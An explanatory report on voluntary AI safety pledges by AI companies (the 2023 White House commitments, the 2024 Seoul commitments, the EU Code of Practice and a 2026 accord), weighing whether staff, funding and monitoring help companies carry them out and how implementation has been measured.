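# Do voluntary AI safety pledges need an organisation behind them? Staff, money, monitoring and implementation

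## What AI companies have promised together, and who runs the promises

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have jointly promised governments several times to test their most capable models for dangers, protect those models from theft and publish information about them. These promises were voluntary, and most of the pledges have no staff, money or monitoring of their own. Do companies carry out such pledges less fully than those with an organisation behind them, and how could outsiders tell?

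A collective pledge is a set of safety commitments that several AI companies, its signatories, accept together without a legal duty to do so. A company safety framework is one developer's own published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and a first company tried it out that September. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month, and METR's *Published company policies* lists eight revisions since. A company can rewrite its framework alone at any time, but it shares the wording of a pledge with the other signatories. In 2024, the main promise companies made together was that each would write a framework.

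### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined all 16 companies.

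The September 2023 text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight promises under the headings of safety, security and trust. In short form, the companies undertook to:

1. have their own staff and outsiders "red-team" new models, that is, attack them on purpose to find out what harm they could do;
2. work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
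3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and disloyal insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and what people should and should not use them for;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
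8. build advanced systems that help with society's greatest challenges, early cancer detection among them.

Some of these promises are much more definite than others. Anyone can find out whether a company pays people who report flaws, but it is much harder to judge whether it has done enough to work "toward" sharing information or to prioritise research on bias. Wang and colleagues found no criteria for this in the text, so they had to write their own to score the companies. They also point out that some promises are a poor fit for some signatories. For example, a promise to protect model weights means little for a company that largely does not develop models.

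In July 2023, the companies limited their model-specific commitments to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. Read literally, these commitments did not cover a company's best model if it trailed GPT-4. When the White House announced the September signatories, it changed the benchmark to the most advanced model of the company making the commitment. This brought every new signatory's next flagship into scope, including those of companies well behind the leaders. Smaller or cheaper models that a company releases below the level of its own best one still fall outside.

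The pledge has no end date. The companies said they intend it to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force, but nobody is responsible for deciding when that has happened. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued later in 2023, was rescinded, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the commitments.

Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* identified two omissions. The companies had made no commitment on how to decide whether to release a model's weights for anyone to download, an issue on which Meta and most of the others disagreed. They also hadn't explained how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A signatory could therefore find something alarming while testing a model, describe it in a report and release the model anyway without breaking any explicit promise.

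The text contains no provision for staff, money or checks. It comes closest in the second commitment, where the companies promise to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta later joined. But the commitment describes such a forum as a place to exchange information and work on standards. It does not make the forum responsible for checking whether companies keep the other seven promises, and Wang and colleagues regard the lack of any mechanism for that as a key flaw in the design.

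### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Governments sought further pledges from the companies at a series of international summits. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. At the next summit, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a fuller pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The UK government emphasised that the group, unlike the White House list, included companies from China and the Middle East.

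More companies joined on 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of companies' published safety policies, covers 20 signatories. Comparing it with the original 16 shows that the new ones are 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. Ten of the 20 had also signed the White House commitments. The other six White House signatories, Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, did not sign the Seoul pledge.

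The Seoul signatories agreed to implement the eight White House promises, which their pledge repeated almost word for word as "current best practices". Companies such as Naver and Mistral AI, which had never dealt with the White House, thereby accepted them too. The new element was a company safety framework focused on severe risks, which each signatory promised to publish by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. This is the only promise in either pledge with a deadline, so it is the easiest to check.

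The pledge text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, has eight numbered paragraphs. The opening four set out how a signatory should handle risk, roughly in the order in which it would do the work:

- The company assesses the risks of a model across its whole life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- It sets thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable without adequate mitigation, and monitors how close a model comes to them.
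- It explains how it will keep risks within those thresholds, for instance by changing how the model behaves or by tightening the security of its weights.
- It lays down what it will do if a model meets or exceeds a threshold. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy the model at all, if no mitigation can bring the risk back below the line.

That last promise fills the gap Ee and O'Brien had found in the White House text, and it is the strongest in either document. But its strength varies by signatory, because each company sets its own threshold, chooses its own mitigations and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. One developer might set its threshold at a model that gives a trained biologist noticeable help with a dangerous virus, and another at a model that can guide an amateur through the entire job. The first developer might then have to withhold a model that the second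 could release, and both would have kept the pledge.

The drafters put some limits on this freedom. Companies should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. They should also explain how they arrived at the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but no one has the power to reject a threshold as too lax.

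In the remaining four paragraphs, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk. They also promise to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to the work, but the text sets no figure or standard for what is sufficient. These resources stay inside each company, and none go to a common office. The companies promise to be open with the public about how they implement the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should share what they withhold with trusted actors such as their home governments, as appropriate. Finally, they promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them, so a company could keep this promise by saying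 that no outsiders take part.

The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. A company that weakens its framework in public has therefore not clearly broken the Seoul pledge, unlike one that quietly ignores its framework.

Some later pledges cover topics other than severe risk. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, a group of companies endorsed two further commitments, which Fortune (2026) presented as safety commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* describes them as commitments to better measure how people use AI in the economy and to better evaluate models across languages and cultures. This information is useful, but the commitments do not limit what a developer may release.

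### What it means to carry out a pledge

Implementation, or carrying out a pledge, happens at three levels, and a company can do well at one and badly at another. The levels are clearest in the Seoul pledge.

The simplest level is whether the company has published the document it promised. Even this can be hard to judge. METR reports that IBM summarised its existing practices for governing AI without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone rather than in a data centre. Whether these documents fulfil the companies' promises depends on how strictly one reads the words "focused on severe risks".

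The next thing to check is content, meaning what the document commits the company to. A framework may define a precise threshold, name the test that would reveal a breach and state who then decides, or it may only offer assurances that the company takes safety seriously. Telling these apart requires careful reading and some technical knowledge, but no information beyond the document itself.

Conduct is the level that matters most for safety. It covers whether the company ran the tests before release, whether anyone with authority saw the results, and whether the company delayed a model when its own rules called for delay. Most of the evidence is inside the company. Wang and colleagues worked only from what companies had disclosed, and they acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without leaving any public trace of it. A company could equally have a well-written framework and still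 act carelessly.

The White House pledge fits this scheme less well because it did not require a single document by a set date. The nearest equivalent is the report that each signatory promised to publish with every significant new model in scope, which should cover safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Reviewers can check whether each report was published, what it contained and whether the testing behind it was sound.

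### Who runs the promises

People might use "an organisation behind a pledge" to mean a secretariat, a dedicated budget or monitoring. Together, these make up a pledge's organisational capacity. A secretariat is a permanent staff who work for the pledge or coalition itself rather than for one member. A dedicated budget is money set aside for running the pledge or coalition. It excludes the companies' own safety spending, so a pledge can have no budget even if its signatories employ hundreds of safety researchers. Monitoring is the regular collection of evidence on whether signatories do what they promised.

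A sanction is a penalty for breaking the pledge, such as expulsion, a fine or bad publicity. It is fairly common to monitor signatories without sanctions, in the hope that embarrassment will make them comply. Sanctions are hard to use without monitoring, because somebody must first establish that a signatory broke the pledge.

The table compares six arrangements on these points and on public reporting. It counts only what belongs to the arrangement itself, so it leaves out METR's list and the work of Wang and colleagues. Both are a kind of monitoring, but outsiders did them on their own initiative, without money or a right to information from the pledges. "None found" means that the text of the arrangement, or the official pages and reports on it, contain no such provision. "Not assessed" means that the point is left open. The Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code from the G7 group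 of large economies, is marked this way throughout.

| Arrangement | Secretariat | Dedicated budget | Monitoring | Public reporting | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | None found | None found | None found | Each company, on significant new models in scope | None found |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | None found | None found | None found | Each company: a safety framework, then transparency on its implementation | None found |
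| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, under an executive director | Yes, from member fees | None found after admission | Annual report on the Forum's own work | None found |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | None of its own; the European Commission's AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories | None found for the Code itself | European Commission, as part of enforcing the AI Act | Commission publishes the list of signatories | Legal enforcement under the AI Act |
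| White House Accord (September 2026) | None found | None found | Each company's own internal team, external auditor and board committee | None found in the text; companies later agreed to announce their process for internal controls | None found |

Leaving the G7 code aside, no arrangement in the table combines a collective pledge with its own staff, its own money and regular checks on its signatories. This makes it hard to tell whether such an organisation would help, because there is no clear AI case to compare with the White House and Seoul pledges. The arrangements that come closest also differ from those pledges in other ways.

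The Frontier Model Forum is an association rather than a pledge. Its *Our mission* describes a non-profit funded by member fees, with an executive director, Chris Meserole, and a board of representatives from the member companies. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue at $3 million in the 2025 financial year. The Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to publicly disclose guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of their models, show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. The criteria include no later inspection and no rule for expelling a member whose practices slip. The annual report covers the Forum's publications, research grants and information-sharing, but not whether members keep the promises they made at the White House or in Seoul. The Forum thus has staff and money,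 two of the three parts of organisational capacity, but uses them for work other than monitoring those promises.

The EU Code of Practice differs in being backed by law. Signing is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act places duties on every provider of general-purpose AI models that it covers, and the Code is one way for a provider to show that it fulfils them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a bridge between the date when those duties began and the later adoption of formal European standards. A provider that declines to sign still has the duties and loses only the convenience of using the Code to show compliance. xAI, for example, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* it must demonstrate by other means that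 it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. For signatories, the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promises that enforcement will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. Public officials therefore do the monitoring, and the signatories do not have to organise or pay for a body of their own. They do meet in a taskforce under the AI Office, which first met in January 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (2026).

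President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord has no legal force, though The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reported it as "morally binding". Each company promises to have an internal team, an independent external auditor and a board committee check its controls. The companies will also meet regularly to work out standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they have no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so their auditors may look for different things. The accord originally set no deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form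 the internal team by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a board committee's review of compliance by 31 January 2027.

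## Three accounts of when voluntary pledges are kept

The signatories of the White House Accord have set dates for hiring auditors and forming internal teams, but they have no shared office to check whether they meet them. Whether that matters depends on why companies keep promises that aren't legally binding. Some researchers hold that a pledge needs an organisation to carry it out. Others, especially economists, hold that companies do what is profitable or legally required, and that a pledge's own staff can do little to change either. The governments that negotiated the AI pledges have mostly taken a third view, that a light pledge is worth having as it is because they can get it quickly and build on it later.

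Few people hold only one of these views, and several of the writers below support more than one.

### A pledge needs an organisation

The argument starts with the wording of the pledges. Before a White House signatory can keep its promise to prioritise research on risks to society, somebody has to decide what the company should have done by a given date. If the pledge has no staff, each company decides for itself and is tempted to choose the reading that fits what it already does. Wang and colleagues found this problem when they read the companies' own accounts of their progress. Meta counted the material it had published about its models as fulfilling its promise to share information, whereas Wang and colleagues gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered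 its AI systems. A secretariat could have settled both questions at the start by writing a page of definitions.

Money matters after the launch, when a pledge usually no longer has ministers and press coverage behind it. A dedicated budget pays somebody to keep asking for reports in the third year, when the people who negotiated the pledge have moved to other jobs.

The partnerships that governments, companies and charities formed around the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg are a warning for AI safety pledges. *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (Pattberg and Widerberg, 2015) summarises research on 340 of them. More than five years after the start, about 38% had little or no measurable output. Of those that did produce something, about 42% were doing things not directly related to their stated goals. Only 15% indicated a budget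 plan, and only 30% seemed to have any staff. These figures describe the group as a whole, so they do not show whether partnerships with staff were more likely to deliver.

Monitoring is supposed to reassure companies that their rivals are keeping their pledges. A company that delays a model to finish its safety tests loses time to any rival that skips them, and it will accept the delay more readily if it can see that its rivals are testing too. In *The Effectiveness of Partnerships*, Andonova and Faul similarly argue that trust and reciprocity in public-private partnerships will gradually weaken unless partners have ways to share information and hold each other to account.

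Wang and colleagues drew three recommendations from the weaknesses of the White House pledge. First, commitments should be precise, stating both the goal and the evidence that would show a company has reached it. Drafters who want to keep the public document short can put this detail in an appendix. Second, commitments should be targeted at particular companies or one layer of the industry, such as the firms that train models. The White House did this in a separate 2024 pledge against AI-generated sexual abuse images, in which Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties because they run different platforms. Third, the public should be able to verify the commitments. For example, each company might publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did about each promise, and in particular whether it did anything it would not have done anyway.

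None of this strictly requires a secretariat, because government officials could draft precise wording and companies could write their own six-month reports. But somebody has to set a format for the reports, follow up on late ones and identify any that lack substance.

Pattberg and Widerberg cast their net wider. They reviewed the research on partnerships for sustainable development, discussed the results with large civil society organisations at two events in 2014, and arrived at nine conditions for success:

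1. The right mix of partners. Members need to have the resources, knowledge and will for the job between them, and a partnership that leaves out a powerful player may do badly.
2. Effective leadership. Somebody has to bring people to the table and drive the difficult early phase, though the research says little about how to produce such leaders.
3. Stringent goals. Precise goals leave less room for interpretation, and vague ones make it hard to check compliance at all.
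4. Sustained funding. No one model works best, but successful organisations have relied on membership fees, voluntary contributions or their own earnings, and have limited the share that comes from any single source.
5. Professional management. This includes clear roles, experienced managers and staff who work exclusively for the partnership.
6. Regular monitoring, reporting and evaluation.
7. Active "meta-governance", meaning coordination with other initiatives and with international goals. If a partnership wants the approval of the United Nations, an office with the power to vet it should do so first.
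8. A favourable political and social context.
9. A good fit with the problem. Partnerships do better where interests converge and the solution is easy to identify than where members compete and nobody is sure what would work.

Funding, staff and monitoring are three of the nine items on Pattberg and Widerberg's list. They cite studies in which partnerships with full-time employees were more effective, and they take this as favouring a formal organisation over a loose network whose secretariat sits inside another body. To avoid red tape, they would limit the bureaucracy to essential coordination. They give three reasons for monitoring, none of which depends on punishing anyone: it lets the partnership learn from its mistakes, it shows people who want to know where the money went, and it makes the partnership more legitimate.

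The other six conditions matter as much for the argument. Pattberg and Widerberg do not rank their conditions, or say how they interact or whether some combinations matter more than others. A partnership with a large budget may also have powerful members and an easy problem, so its success may not be due to the budget. Frontier AI is a hard problem because the signatories compete fiercely and nobody yet knows which safeguards will be enough, so a secretariat that worked well for a vaccine partnership could still fail here.

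Andonova and Faul, who work in the same field, disagree. They expect a partnership to work better if its members agree in suitable detail who is responsible for what and set up a way to hold each other accountable. They call this "sophisticated contracting", and they doubt that delegating functions to a central body is enough to achieve it, because the members may still not agree on what they are supposed to do. They offer this as a proposition to explore in their case studies, not as a result. If it is right, a pledge with clear wording and regular public reports could do better than a vaguely worded one with an office.

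### Companies keep the promises that pay

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a group whose members would all gain from a common good may still fail to provide it, because each member can free ride, enjoying the good without contributing to it. An industry's reputation is a good of this kind. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the main American chemical trade association set up in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. Every company therefore stood to gain if all became safer, but each would gain from its competitors' improvements whether or not it spent anything on its own plants.

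According to King and Lenox, many economists, including the economic historian Avner Greif, expect self-regulation without explicit penalties to fail. It can fail through adverse selection, where bad performers join to hide among the good ones because the association cannot keep them out. It can also fail through moral hazard, where a company may adopt the outward form of the standard without doing the real work because nobody can observe it.

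Signing may even make matters worse, because companies that have all signed the same text look alike. Without a common standard, they would respond to public pressure in slightly different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen and compare it to insurance. After an accident, a member can argue that it was not negligent because it followed accepted practice. An AI developer that had signed the Seoul commitments and published a thin framework could make the same argument.

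A secretariat does little to change these incentives, especially if the signatories pay for it. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that American trade associations depend on members' dues, have executives from member firms on their boards, and worry constantly about losing members. A company that feels pressed too hard can resign and still benefit from much of the association's lobbying. King and Lenox add that competition law often restricts the penalties that companies in one industry may impose on each other. The association behind Responsible Care contacted members that were falling behind and offered to help them, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox found no sign that members cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies did. Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) had earlier identified collective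 action problems among Responsible Care's weaknesses.

Companies still need a reason to sign on this view, and Nash suggests that trade associations' environmental codes functioned mainly to ward off regulation. She counted only about seven national trade associations in the United States, out of thousands, that had written such codes. Most served industries that the public distrusted, such as chemicals, oil and forestry. The pharmaceutical industry had also had serious accidents, but it enjoyed more public goodwill and had no plans for a code.

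King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders" to work. Outsiders have no competitors to favour or punish, and informed ones can tell real improvements from those that exist only on paper. State regulators, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaigners with access to good data could play this role. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later put a direct way of penalising members that break the rules first among the requirements, followed by clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties. He adds that the better programmes have forums where members can negotiate new rules as circumstances change.

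The incentive view allows for some pledges to be kept without penalties. Olson thought that small groups could manage without them, and that one or two members with a great deal at stake might do all the work themselves. King and Lenox give the example of DuPont, which was so closely tied to the chemical industry's reputation that it could gain from raising standards even while others benefited without contributing. The leading AI companies are also few and well known, so an economist of this school could expect the biggest developers to keep many of their promises without a secretariat, and the smaller signatories to keep few.

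The other qualification is that an association funded by its members can discipline them when strict enforcement helps them keep customers. The National Association of Chemical Distributors expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to submit their environmental policies to an outside reviewer, and later expelled nine more for refusing on-site audits. Nash attributes this to the distributors' relations with their customers. Chemical manufacturers had begun to audit the distributors they used and could take their business elsewhere. Many distributors were tired of a different audit from each manufacturer and wanted a single one that all would accept.

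### Light pledges are worth having as they are

Governments that defend the AI pledges compare them with the alternatives available at the time, which often meant nothing at all. The White House collected its first 15 signatures between July and September 2023. It stressed that the companies had chosen to act "immediately" and called the commitments a critical step toward responsible AI. It also promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities as the pace of innovation increased. Setting up, funding and staffing an office would have taken longer, and some companies might have refused to sign if signing meant inspection.

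A pledge can also reach companies that no single legislature governs. After the Seoul announcement of May 2024, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called it a "world first" that so many leading AI companies from so many parts of the globe had agreed to the same commitments, and said this set a precedent for global standards on AI safety. Wang and colleagues, despite their criticism, concede that voluntary measures can align practice across countries with different legal and political systems.

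A second advantage of light pledges is that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment and aim at something other than the least legal risk. A company's safety researchers can adopt a new test this year and drop it the next if it turns out to measure the wrong thing, whereas under a statute its lawyers will ask which test would satisfy a court. Defenders of light pledges see this as a large benefit because the technology changes every few months.

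The pledges have changed quickly. Within a year of the first White House announcement, the administration had widened the scope of its text and the Seoul signatories had added a promise to withhold a model in extreme cases. The signatories of the 2026 Accord agreed on deadlines about nine weeks after signing. Each change made the promises firmer, and none had to be delayed until there was a permanent staff.

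King and Lenox describe how some organisational scholars think a pledge can affect behaviour without enforcement, before testing that view against the economists'. On this view, companies may shame a laggard in private meetings or expose it in public. Managers may come to see the promised conduct as normal and write it into their own routines. Members may copy whatever works for others, if it also pays. A pledge also gives outsiders a standard to judge a company by. Wang and colleagues, for example, scored companies on points taken word for word from the White House commitments. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, welcomed the Seoul thresholds on similar grounds, saying that it was vital to get international agreement on "red lines".

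Some signatories have used the pledges in this way. At least eight of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments have published material on how they are meeting them. Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments under several pledges alongside the actions it has taken, and shows where the pledges overlap. Wang and colleagues recommend this format to all major developers, but they do not treat the page as proof that Anthropic meets their standard.

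Defenders also present the pledges as a stage on the way to law, as the White House signatories did with theirs. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who was leading an international report on AI risks, called the Seoul pledge an important step and said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. The British government was less definite. Asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, the responsible department said that the agreements spoke for themselves, according to Computer Weekly's report on the summit.

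Andonova and Faul describe two possibilities that other researchers have raised about voluntary partnerships. They may give governments and companies a focal point for building formal rules, or they may settle on the least that everyone will accept and crowd out something stronger. Wang and colleagues worry about the second, since a company that announces a commitment can seem to be taking significant action while changing nothing. An early case supports their concern. According to Computer Weekly, four major developers agreed at Bletchley in November 2023 to open their systems to British government testers before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to do so. A defender could reply that the pledge made this embarrassing report possible, but the report still depended on a newspaper happening to ask.

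### An illustration of a company's choice

The disagreement becomes clearer with a simple sum. The figures here are invented and serve only as an illustration.

Suppose that keeping a promise costs a company c, for instance in testing and lost time. The company gains b from keeping it, perhaps through safer products or grateful customers. If it breaks the promise, there is a chance p that somebody notices, and the company then suffers a loss S, such as a fine, expulsion or bad publicity. A company that cares only about its own balance of gains and losses will comply if

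b + pS ≥ c.

Suppose complying costs a company 10 (c) and brings it a benefit of 4 (b). The expected penalty for a breach, pS, must then be at least 6 to make up the difference. If outsiders would notice only one breach in ten, p is 0.1 and the loss, S, must be at least 60. If they would notice six in ten, a loss of 10 is enough. Better monitoring can therefore substitute for harsher punishment, which is useful to an association that may not impose large fines. But if S is zero, pS is zero however large p is, so better monitoring can't make up the difference.

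A secretariat can also lower the cost of keeping a pledge by supplying ready-made tests and report templates, so that each company spends less on developing its own. The table shows how large the loss must be if this cuts the cost from 10 to 7 and b stays at 4.

| Chance that somebody notices a breach (p) | Smallest sufficient loss (S) if c = 10 | Smallest sufficient loss (S) if c = 7 |
|---|---|---|
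| 0.1 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 5 |

If the secretariat could bring the cost down to 4, the company would comply without any threat of punishment.

Nash sorts the chemical, forestry and textile codes on two scales that correspond closely to p and S. Her monitoring scale runs from a company monitoring itself, through self-reporting and peer checks, to compulsory third-party verification and public review. Her sanctions scale runs from a manager's own conscience and peer pressure to expulsion, public disclosure and compulsory fines. A scheme can score high on one scale and low on the other. Precise wording helps with both monitoring and sanctions, because nobody can detect or punish the breach of a vague promise.

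The same figures show why Olson's problem arises. Suppose there are 16 signatories, and each one that complies gains 4 itself and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the other 15. If all comply, each company receives 4 + 15 and pays 10, so it ends up 9 better off than if nobody had complied. But a company that quietly stops complying while the others continue saves 10 and gives up only 4, so it ends up 15 better off instead of 9. Every company can reason this way, and if they all do, the benefit disappears. A very large company with much more at stake, which gained 11 instead of 4 from its own compliance, would comply whatever the others did.

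Supporters of a secretariat can object that the sum treats b and c as fixed when they may depend on what other companies do. Suppose testing itself accounts for only 3 of the cost of 10, and the other 7 is the lead the company loses to rivals that do not test. If monitoring shows that the rivals are testing too, the 7 disappears. The cost is then 3, the gain is still 4, and the company complies even though S is zero. This works only if the company wants to keep its promise as long as others keep theirs. A company that would rather overtake its rivals will treat the news that they are testing as an opportunity to do so.

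Defenders of light pledges expect b to rise over the years as managers, staff and customers come to take safety testing for granted, and they count the threat of future legislation as part of S. Neither shows up in the first months after a pledge is signed.

### Where the accounts part

The accounts disagree partly about what counts as implementation. If a government wanted a pledge to set a precedent, a signatory that publishes its framework has already done much of what the pledge was for. King and Lenox instead judged conduct, by measuring how much toxic material each plant released. The same company can pass by one standard and fail by the other. Responsible Care required members to reduce waste continually but set no amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Andonova and Faul, drawing on political scientists such as George Downs, caution that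 a group can keep all its promises because it promised so little. Fully implementing an easy pledge may therefore do less for safety than partly implementing a hard one.

People who agree on the measure can still disagree about causes. Companies that pay for a joint organisation may be those that meant to keep their promises anyway, in which case the organisation gets credit for a selection effect. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, a result that fits all three accounts. A believer in organisations will point to the Forum's staff and its technical reports. An economist will reply that the members include some of the largest and most exposed companies in the field, and a defender of light pledges will reply that they did well under a pledge with no secretariat of its own. Deciding between these accounts would require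 knowing what the same companies would have done without the Forum. Data on companies before and after they joined would help, as would a comparison with non-members of similar size and fame.

The rival explanations also have different practical consequences. If how much a company does to keep its pledge depends on its size or its customers' demands, money for a secretariat will mostly help the companies that need it least. If it depends on how hard the problem is, the success of a scheme for chemical distributors is weak evidence about frontier AI, where even a willing company may not know how to keep a dangerous model within safe limits. And if companies act because they fear legislation, a pledge will lose its force once they no longer expect a law, however well staffed the organisation behind it is.

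The accounts disagree most about monitoring without sanctions. Pattberg and Widerberg expect it to help, because partners learn from it and the public can see results. On the strict version of the incentive view, it should have no effect unless somebody reacts to the findings. Publishing a company's failure is itself a sanction if customers, investors or recruits care about it. It is therefore useful to compare schemes that keep their findings confidential, schemes that publish them with names attached, and schemes that also expel or fine members. If members behave much the same under confidential monitoring as under none, that would support the economists' incentive view.

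## How implementation is measured, and what the scores can show

Testing the three accounts requires measuring how fully companies keep their promises. Outsiders have done this for the AI pledges, each at a different level of implementation. METR tracks which companies have published a framework, the research group SaferAI has scored what the frameworks contain, and Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclose about their conduct.

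### Has the company published a framework?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, monitors the Seoul pledge through its Seoul Commitment Tracker, and METR monitors it through a running list. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR listed 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework.

The share of signatories with a framework depends on which documents and which signatories are counted, as an undated and probably slightly older version of METR's list shows. It names 11 companies with a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Seven signatories had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung, whose documents only partly fit the promise, are in neither group. On a strict count, which does not accept the IBM and Samsung documents,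 11 of the 20 signatories (55%) had published a framework. Accepting those documents raises the share to 65%. Among the 16 original signatories, the strict count is 10 (62.5%).

The list is lenient in some ways. It includes an xAI document marked as a draft and an OpenAI one marked as a beta version. A company that published a year late counts the same as one that met the deadline. METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing its contents.

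The count can also miss unpublished documents. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must supply a framework to the European Commission's AI Office, but a company that did so without publishing it could be missing from METR's list. That company would still have broken its Seoul promise to publish one.

### What do the frameworks commit companies to?

A company can publish a framework that binds it to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined 12 frameworks for SaferAI to find out how much each company had actually committed itself to. They took their standard from earlier work that adapted risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking to advanced AI. It has four parts:

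- Risk identification: how the company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: the greatest risk the company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity, and the measurements that would show it is getting close.
- Risk treatment: the protections the company will use, specified in advance.
- Risk governance: who decides, who checks the decision and what the public gets to know.

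The second part relies on pairs of thresholds. For example, a company might write that if a model passes a certain test of hacking ability, the security around its weights must already be good enough to stop a criminal gang. If the company cannot reach that level, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

Stelling and colleagues divided the four parts into 65 criteria, gave some more weight than others, and scored every company on each. For each of the 780 scores, they published their reasoning, supporting quotations and a suggestion for improvement. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

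They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion. Suppose there were two companies and two equally weighted criteria. One company scores 60% and 0%, for a total of 30%, and the other scores 0% and 40%, for a total of 20%. A company that copied the better practice on each criterion would total 50%. Across the real frameworks, this "peer ceiling" is 54%, three times the median score. The table gives the figures for each part.

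| Part of the standard | Best practice among peers | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow from other industries there, while some methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. A company can't easily argue that a commitment is impossible when a competitor has already made it. But even a company that copied all its competitors' best commitments would fall well short of the standard, so part of the shortfall is common to the whole industry.

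The standard includes criteria that are not in the Seoul pledge, so an 18% score does not mean that a company has kept 18% of the pledge. One such criterion is having a dedicated executive risk officer, for which the median score is 0%. Another is involving internal auditors, on which seven of the 12 companies score 0%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation or nuclear power.

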